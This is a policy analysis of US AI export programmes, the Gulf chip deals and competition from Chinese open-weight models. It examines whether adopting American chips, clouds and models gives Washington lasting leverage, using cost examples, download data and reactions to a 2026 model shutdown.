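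Critics of the Gulf deals worry most about Chinese access. Companies such as G42 could rent computing power to Chinese customers, and officials argued over G42's licences partly for that reason. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that licence-free access prevents such arguments within the administration. Senator Elizabeth Warren also objects that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX, a state-backed investment company, bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency business. The July rule provides for favourable treatment of MGX's licence applications.

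BIS answers that it has an export control officer in the UAE, works with local authorities and has kept its restrictions on forbidden users and uses. The November limit on supplying computing power to Chinese companies also applies in the UAE. These protections are good for a large campus that American companies run, where missing racks or a large Chinese customer would be hard to hide. They are weaker for chips that the Emirati armed forces buy without a licence and install at their own sites, where American operators are less likely to be present and inspectors may not get in.

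### Computing power leaving the United States

The planned campus is large enough to affect where the world's computing power is located. At full size it could run about 2.8 million Blackwell chips, almost half the number of AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. While chips are scarce, those sent to the campus would not be available to American data centres. Unlike the January rule on H200 sales to China, the July rule for the UAE does not require exporters to protect American orders.

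Supporters reply that American developers often wait years for a grid connection, while Gulf governments can provide land and electricity quickly. A chip may therefore be running sooner in Abu Dhabi than in Virginia, and an American company can still sell its output. The Emirati promise to finance equally large data centres in the United States would also help, if the money arrives and the projects can get enough power. The risk of theft or seizure, which worried advocates of the AI Diffusion Rule, would remain.

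### Who wants five layers, and who pays?

Demand for complete packages is uncertain because many buyers already have part of what they need. A bank may have a cloud provider and want only a better model, while a government may want chips for a data centre it has already built. Commerce has partly allowed for this. The call for proposals lets a buyer take only part of a package, and the new route for individual deals drops the requirement for all five layers. A complete package could still help a small country that would otherwise have to find and vet each supplier.

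Such countries are also the most likely to need a loan. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips costs roughly $3 million, so the racks for a data centre with 10,000 chips would cost more than $400 million, before land, buildings or electricity. The Development Finance Corporation can have up to $205 billion of commitments outstanding, and the Export-Import Bank $135 billion, across all industries. China's state lenders and agencies provided around $2 trillion abroad between 2000 and 2023. That is a cumulative total rather than a limit on outstanding commitments, so the figures are not directly comparable, but China plainly has much more experience of financing other countries' infrastructure.

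Still, either American agency could afford a $400 million project. Slow approvals and strict lending rules may be bigger obstacles than total funding, especially if a Chinese bank answers faster.

### What China offers instead

Chips are the weakest part of what China offers other countries. In 2025 Huawei offered buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand only a few thousand older Ascend chips, and in 2026 the company still could not meet demand in China. A Gulf state that wants hundreds of thousands of advanced chips therefore has no realistic Chinese alternative yet.

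Chinese companies are stronger in cloud services. Alibaba and Huawei both offer them from data centres in Saudi Arabia, and Alibaba has others across Southeast Asia. A customer can rent what it needs by the hour and leave the provider to buy the chips. But the chip shortage limits how much advanced computing power these companies can add, and some foreign governments worry about Beijing's access to their data.

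Open-weight models are China's most competitive AI export. A ministry can download one for free and run it on its own small server, without a consortium or a loan. It can also adapt the model to a local language. In 2025, AI Singapore, a government-backed research programme, built a new version of its Southeast Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen.

Buyers can therefore combine the US and Chinese offers, for example by running a Chinese model on American chips. The export programme can exclude such a pairing from its own packages, but it cannot stop buyers from using it in their own data centres. American companies have to persuade these buyers that their models are worth paying for, which is harder when the best free Chinese models are only months behind.

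## Whether adoption binds foreign users to the United States

The export programme, the Gulf deals and the case for selling chips to China all assume that people who build on American AI will keep depending on it. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion*, written early in Trump's second term, recommends trade agreements that "encourage reliance on trusted American AI and cloud providers".

The assumption that adoption binds foreign users to the United States combines three claims. Lock-in means a user would lose more than it gained by changing supplier. Leverage means Washington can use that dependence to get what it wants. Durability means the dependence survives being used this way. Any of these can fail while the others hold. A hospital may be locked in to an American records system without giving Washington leverage, because no president would switch the system off. Leverage may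 also not last, since a government may give in to one American threat and then spend ten years making sure nobody can repeat it.

### When a user stays

A user stays with a supplier while the cost of switching exceeds the expected gain:

expected gain = savings + (chance of a cut-off × loss it would cause)

The risk of a cut-off is a reason to switch only if the new supplier is more dependable. The prices and risks below are invented unless a source is cited.

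Suppose a Danish insurer pays $2 million a year for an American model that reads claims. Running an open-weight model on rented servers would cost $800,000 a year, saving $2.4 million over two years. The insurer estimates a 5 percent chance that Washington will cut off the American model in that time. The resulting delays would cost $2 million, so avoiding that risk is worth another $100,000. Rewriting prompts, testing the new model and retraining staff would cost $600,000, so the insurer should switch, almost entirely because the open-weight model is cheaper.

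Better quality could keep the insurer with the American model. If that model caught an extra $1.3 million of fraud each year, the insurer would lose money by leaving even if switching were free. But a customer who stays for quality is not locked in and may leave when a competitor catches up.

Suppose a government owns a data centre with 10,000 B200s, whose racks cost about $400 million, and is considering replacing them with Huawei's Ascend 950DT. It would need about 45,000 Ascend chips by Epoch AI's conversion, and these would cost $1.7 billion at the price Reuters reported. The order would take a seventh of the 950DTs Huawei is likely to make in 2026. If the government puts the chance of an American cut-off at 10 percent and the resulting loss at $2 billion, switching would avoid an expected loss of only $200 million.

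The result changes when the B200s reach the end of their life, because the government then has to buy new chips anyway. If a Chinese supplier could match American chips by then at a price $100 million higher, and converting the software cost $50 million, switching would cost only $150 million.

| | Insurer changes its model | Government replaces working chips | Government buys its next chips |
|---|---|---|---|
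| Cost of switching | $0.6 million | $1,700 million | $150 million |
| Savings | $2.4 million | None | None |
| Chance of cut-off × loss | $0.1 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Decision | Leaves | Stays | Leaves |

Chips therefore bind a buyer most tightly just after delivery. When the buyer orders again, its choice depends mainly on whether anyone else has comparable chips to sell.

### Turning dependence into leverage

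Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* how governments use this kind of dependence. They observe that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs. Banks, for example, arrange international payments through SWIFT, a messaging service near Brussels that had about 11,000 member institutions by 2016. Each new member made the service more useful to the others and harder to leave.

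A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or deny others its use, which they call the chokepoint effect. Each power requires physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, plus domestic laws and agencies suited to the job. The United States, for example, had jurisdiction over many of the internet's hubs and could spy on the traffic, but it had no institutions that could make American internet companies cut other countries off. Some markets have no hub. Oil, for instance, comes from so many sellers that no single government can control access to it.

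American AI chips are a good chokepoint because the foreign direct product rule gives Washington jurisdiction over chips made in Taiwan, and BIS can refuse export licences. But a refusal stops only new deliveries, and officials cannot see what an installed chip is computing. Cloud services give Washington a way to monitor users and cut them off, because providers know their customers and can close their accounts. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American investigators can also demand data that American providers store abroad.

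Closed models are a harder case for the theory. In June 2026 Washington clearly had jurisdiction over Anthropic, but its legal authority to treat the use of a model as an export was doubtful. Anthropic still shut off its models on the day of the order. A government may not need well-designed institutions if companies have too much to lose by fighting a questionable order.

Open-weight models have no effective chokepoint. Hugging Face, an American company, runs the main site for downloading them and could block access, but users would still have their existing copies and could get others from ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba.

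### Lock-in at each layer

The table gives a judgement on how hard it is to leave each part of the American AI stack.

| Layer | What keeps the user | Time needed to leave | What Washington can cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Few comparable chips, software written for Nvidia | Years | New deliveries |
| Cloud services | Stored data, security settings, trained staff | Months to years | The whole service |
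| Closed models | Quality, tested prompts | Days to months | The whole service |
| Open-weight models | Adaptations to one model | Days to months | Almost nothing already downloaded |
| Applications | Records, staff habits, contracts | Months to years | Accounts and updates |

Chip buyers stay with Nvidia partly because of CUDA, but outside China the shortage of alternatives matters more. Dependence caused by a shortage can end once another supplier has enough chips to sell, though customers with years of CUDA software may hesitate to switch even then.

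Cloud services probably create the strongest lock-in, in the ordinary sense of the term. A bank that wants to leave must move its data, rebuild its access controls and replace any databases that only its current provider offers. Britain's competition regulator found in 2025 that fewer than 1 percent of cloud customers switch provider each year, though some no doubt stay because they are satisfied. From January 2027 the European Union's Data Act will ban the fees providers charge departing customers, but customers will still have to do the work of moving.

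Applications can lock users in similarly. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein decided in 2024 to replace Microsoft's office software and finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes to another system in October 2025. This shows that a public administration can switch, though few have tried on that scale.

Models are the easiest layer to change. Many accept requests in nearly the same format, so a developer can sometimes switch by editing a few lines of code. Checking that the new model handles the company's own tasks well is harder. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the American start-up Lindy dropped Anthropic's tools altogether for DeepSeek's V4. A company can also prepare to switch by testing a second model and keeping it ready.

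### Why one sale need not lead to the next

A country that buys American chips can still run Chinese models on them. In the United Arab Emirates, G42 had given up its Huawei equipment to get American chips, but in September 2025 it and a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen and served on chips from the American company Cerebras.

Dean Ball, the main staff author of the order behind the export programme, warned that American taxpayers could end up subsidising foreign data centres that run Chinese models, according to AI Frontiers. He proposed that American model developers build and run data centres abroad with chip suppliers, as OpenAI does in its "OpenAI for Countries" projects.

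AI Frontiers goes further and argues that chip exports currently help Chinese models more than American ones. Many companies and governments want models they can adapt and run privately, and most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The argument is plausible for chips that customers run themselves, but less so for a site like the Abu Dhabi campus, where OpenAI will decide what runs on much of the first gigawatt. The operator's nationality is probably a better predictor of which models a data centre will run than the chips are.

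Adopting Chinese models could also lead users to Chinese chips. Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Beijing supports open weights partly to help domestic chipmakers, which can tune their products to run these models well. A foreign company that already uses DeepSeek would then have one less reason to avoid Huawei's chips. For now this link is weak, because Huawei has few chips to export and DeepSeek's models also run well on Nvidia's.

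### How widely people use Chinese models

The fullest download figures come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face. Alibaba's Qwen family overtook Meta's Llama in total downloads in September 2025, with 325.4 million to Llama's 323.7 million. By March 2026, Qwen had 942 million downloads and Llama had 476 million. Chinese models together had 1.15 billion, compared with 723 million for American models.

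| Measure of open-weight use | Chinese share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Total downloads | 56% | To March 2026 |
| New models adapted from existing ones | 70% | February 2026 |
| Text processed through OpenRouter | 73% | January 2026 |

OpenRouter lets developers use many companies' models through one account. Its figures cover only the ten most-used open-weight models each month, and its customers are not typical because they want to be able to switch between models.

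Downloads also measure use only roughly. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including those from automated tests that repeatedly fetch the same small model, while a company that downloads a model once may count only once even if it serves a million customers. About three quarters of the downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which account for much of Qwen's lead. Among large models, Lambert and Brand found unusually strong demand for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, so American open-weight models can still attract users.

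The biggest omission from the table is direct use of closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude, so a 70 percent share of open-weight activity is a much smaller share of all AI use. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) allows a rough comparison for scientific research. Among papers that used a single family of models, Qwen appeared in 22 percent and accounted for half of all open-weight use, which implies that open-weight models appeared in about 44 percent of these papers. Chinese families made up 60.5 percent of that use, or about 27 percent of the papers, a large share but well short of dominance.

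The same data suggest that open-weight users are not very loyal. Europe's share of newly adapted models fell from 58 percent in January 2024 to 4 percent in February 2026, as developers moved from France's Mistral to Llama and then to Qwen. Llama's share fell from 44 percent in August 2024 to 11 percent. Qwen's popularity may not give Alibaba a lasting hold over developers, just as Llama's early popularity did not give Meta one.

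### American companies that use Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They warn that Beijing is using low prices and state support to build "long-term dependence". In the headline of the *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which announced the findings, the House Select Committee on China accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted". Howard Lutnick had earlier said he hoped Chinese developers would get "addicted" to American chips.

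The committees studied three companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an Airbnb support assistant based on Qwen handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned of this only after an outside developer recognised the original model. DoorDash had approved 25 families of Chinese models for more than trivial use.

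DoorDash also told the committees that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to another model almost immediately. The company has an interest in making its dependence look small. Still, its estimate is consistent with how quickly developers have changed models elsewhere.

The chairmen's evidence therefore shows more clearly that Chinese models are popular than that American companies cannot easily replace them. If DoorDash can replace most of its Chinese models almost at once, a foreign company can probably replace an American model about as quickly.

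Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer, so their use of these models gave China influence over technology but no direct revenue. That may change, because some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the chairmen. A company can keep running an older model under its original licence, but models become outdated quickly, and it may have to accept new terms to get the next version.

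American companies choose Chinese open-weight models mainly because they are cheap, adaptable and good enough. In the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, six of these models placed above the best American open-weight model. The chairmen want the government to support American open-weight models and bar Chinese ones from federal contract work. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies says the report matters because it explains the risk of not competing seriously in cheap open models. A ban would reduce the use of Chinese models in government work, but a good American alternative would also reach private and foreign users.

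### The comparison with Huawei's networks

The chairmen compare Chinese models with the telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it.

Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, uses Huawei's history to justify selling American technology abroad, rather than to warn Americans against Chinese technology as the chairmen do. According to AI Frontiers, he argues that countries bought from Huawei because the United States failed to put together and export an attractive alternative.

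The comparison fits the way Chinese models have spread. They are cheap and meet a real need, and many users give security little thought. The chairmen also have a good point that the models are hard to trace. An inspector can find a radio on a mobile phone mast, but a company may depend on a Chinese model without knowing it, because a developer can adapt the model, rename it and put it inside another product.

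The comparison with Huawei fits much less well on the cost of removal. Replacing Huawei equipment meant sending crews to thousands of sites, buying new radios and keeping phone service running in the meantime, while replacing a model mostly takes software work and testing. As AI Frontiers points out, telecoms equipment also ties the buyer to its maker's software, whereas an AI chip can run models from anyone.

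A telecoms supplier usually maintains its equipment and sends updates, which gives it continuing access to the network. The developer of an open-weight model has no such access when customers run the model on their own servers, so Moonshot cannot switch off Composer 2. An open-weight model might still contain hidden flaws or political bias, and the chairmen cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. These risks are a reason to test the models carefully, whether or not they are hard to replace.

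An American-run cloud is more like a Huawei network than a downloaded Chinese model is. The supplier operates the equipment, controls the updates and can stop the service, and the customer would need a long time to switch suppliers. If Kratsios is right that networks of this kind create lasting influence, the export programme should value contracts to run data centres more than one-off sales of chips.

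### Reactions to the shutdown and the chip rule

The day after Anthropic shut off Fable and Mythos in June 2026, Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) described the European reaction in its headline as a "wake-up call". Foreign users regained access to Fable on 1 July, but the settlement included no guarantee against another shutoff.

European governments were already trying to reduce this risk. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. In June 2025 Mistral announced a European cloud service that would start with 18,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems. Such sites would have let a French hospital switch to a European model on a European cloud during the June shutdown, but because they depend on Nvidia for hardware, they would not protect Europe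 from a halt to chip exports.

The Gulf governments have made a similar choice on a larger scale. They accept American chips and operators, but reserve part of the computing power for local companies such as G42 and QAI. If Washington ordered American companies to stop serving foreigners, the local companies' chips could still run Emirati, European or Chinese open-weight models.

The November 2026 rule on who may use chips abroad met with less defiance. Malaysia, one of the countries it singled out, advised its data centres to avoid companies that the United States had blacklisted. Malaysia's data-centre industry needs Nvidia chips, so it could not easily do otherwise. Two or three weeks is too little time to judge the country's long-term plans, but its first response suggests that control over chips still gives the United States leverage.

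Companies have been splitting their work among several models, though mostly to save money. 华侨网's *真香！西方巨头悄悄换上中国AI模型，物美价廉且开放权重* (2026), a Chinese summary of a July Financial Times article, reports that DoorDash gives routine tasks to Moonshot's Kimi and keeps Anthropic's Fable for the hardest. DoorDash's co-founder said the combination was cheaper and worked much better than Anthropic's models alone. Siemens uses models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral, Nvidia and the leading American developers. Its chief executive, Roland Busch, sees "no disadvantages" in using Chinese open-weight models to train its industrial AI, according to The News.

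These companies would probably have done much the same without the June shutdown. But splitting work to save money also protects a company against a cut-off. If Washington withdrew Fable again, DoorDash's routine tasks would continue.

### Does each use of leverage teach users to hedge?

Farrell and Newman expect that the more a government exploits its control of a network, the more others will try to escape it. Users stay only while they expect the network to do them more good than harm, and each threat raises the harm they expect. Fear of dependence also led banks to create SWIFT. In the 1970s, the New York bank now called Citibank developed its own messaging system, and other banks built SWIFT so that they would not have to rely on it. SWIFT later became the hub that Western governments used against their adversaries.

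In a more recent example, Washington cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American suppliers in 2018, which Farrell and Newman believe led Beijing to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. China had set up its national chip fund four years earlier, so the ZTE case mainly strengthened an existing policy. But it also gave Chinese companies that had been content with American chips a reason to take the risk of a cut-off seriously.

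The reply is that hedging matters little if the alternatives are poor. Russia built its own financial messaging system after Western governments threatened in 2014 to cut it off from SWIFT, but the system still carried mostly domestic messages when the European Union disconnected several large Russian banks in 2022. Huawei cannot yet meet Chinese demand for AI chips, so a foreign government that resents American conditions cannot fill a large data centre with Chinese chips instead.

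Chinese models are not a completely safe alternative either. Cheung and Wang report that Beijing is moving towards a tiered system, in which developers could release basic models freely but would keep the most sensitive ones for use inside China. A company that left Anthropic for DeepSeek might then lose access to the best models for a second time. It is safer to stay able to use several suppliers.

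Adoption binds foreign users more tightly to American chips than to American models. No country can quickly replace Nvidia, so Washington can probably use its control over chips several more times before buyers can switch to another supplier. But buyers who expect further restrictions will be more willing to fund alternatives and try the first competitive ones. Users of American models can easily hedge against restrictions now.

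A hedge also weakens American leverage over customers who stay. Suppose the Danish insurer keeps its American model after all, but tests an open-weight model and holds it in reserve. A cut-off that would have cost it $2 million might then cost $200,000. Washington would have lost most of its leverage over the insurer without any change in American sales figures.

How Washington uses its leverage probably also matters. A published rule against supplying Chinese military laboratories gives a Danish insurer little reason to worry. The June order, however, cut off friendly and hostile countries alike, with almost no public evidence to justify it, so customers in friendly countries could reasonably conclude that good behaviour would not protect them.

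Farrell and Newman think losing allies would hurt the United States most, because allies are the users able to build alternatives or control other parts of the network. This is especially true of AI chips, because Washington needs the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan to help keep advanced technology from China. It could lose their cooperation on export controls long before any of them stopped buying American AI.
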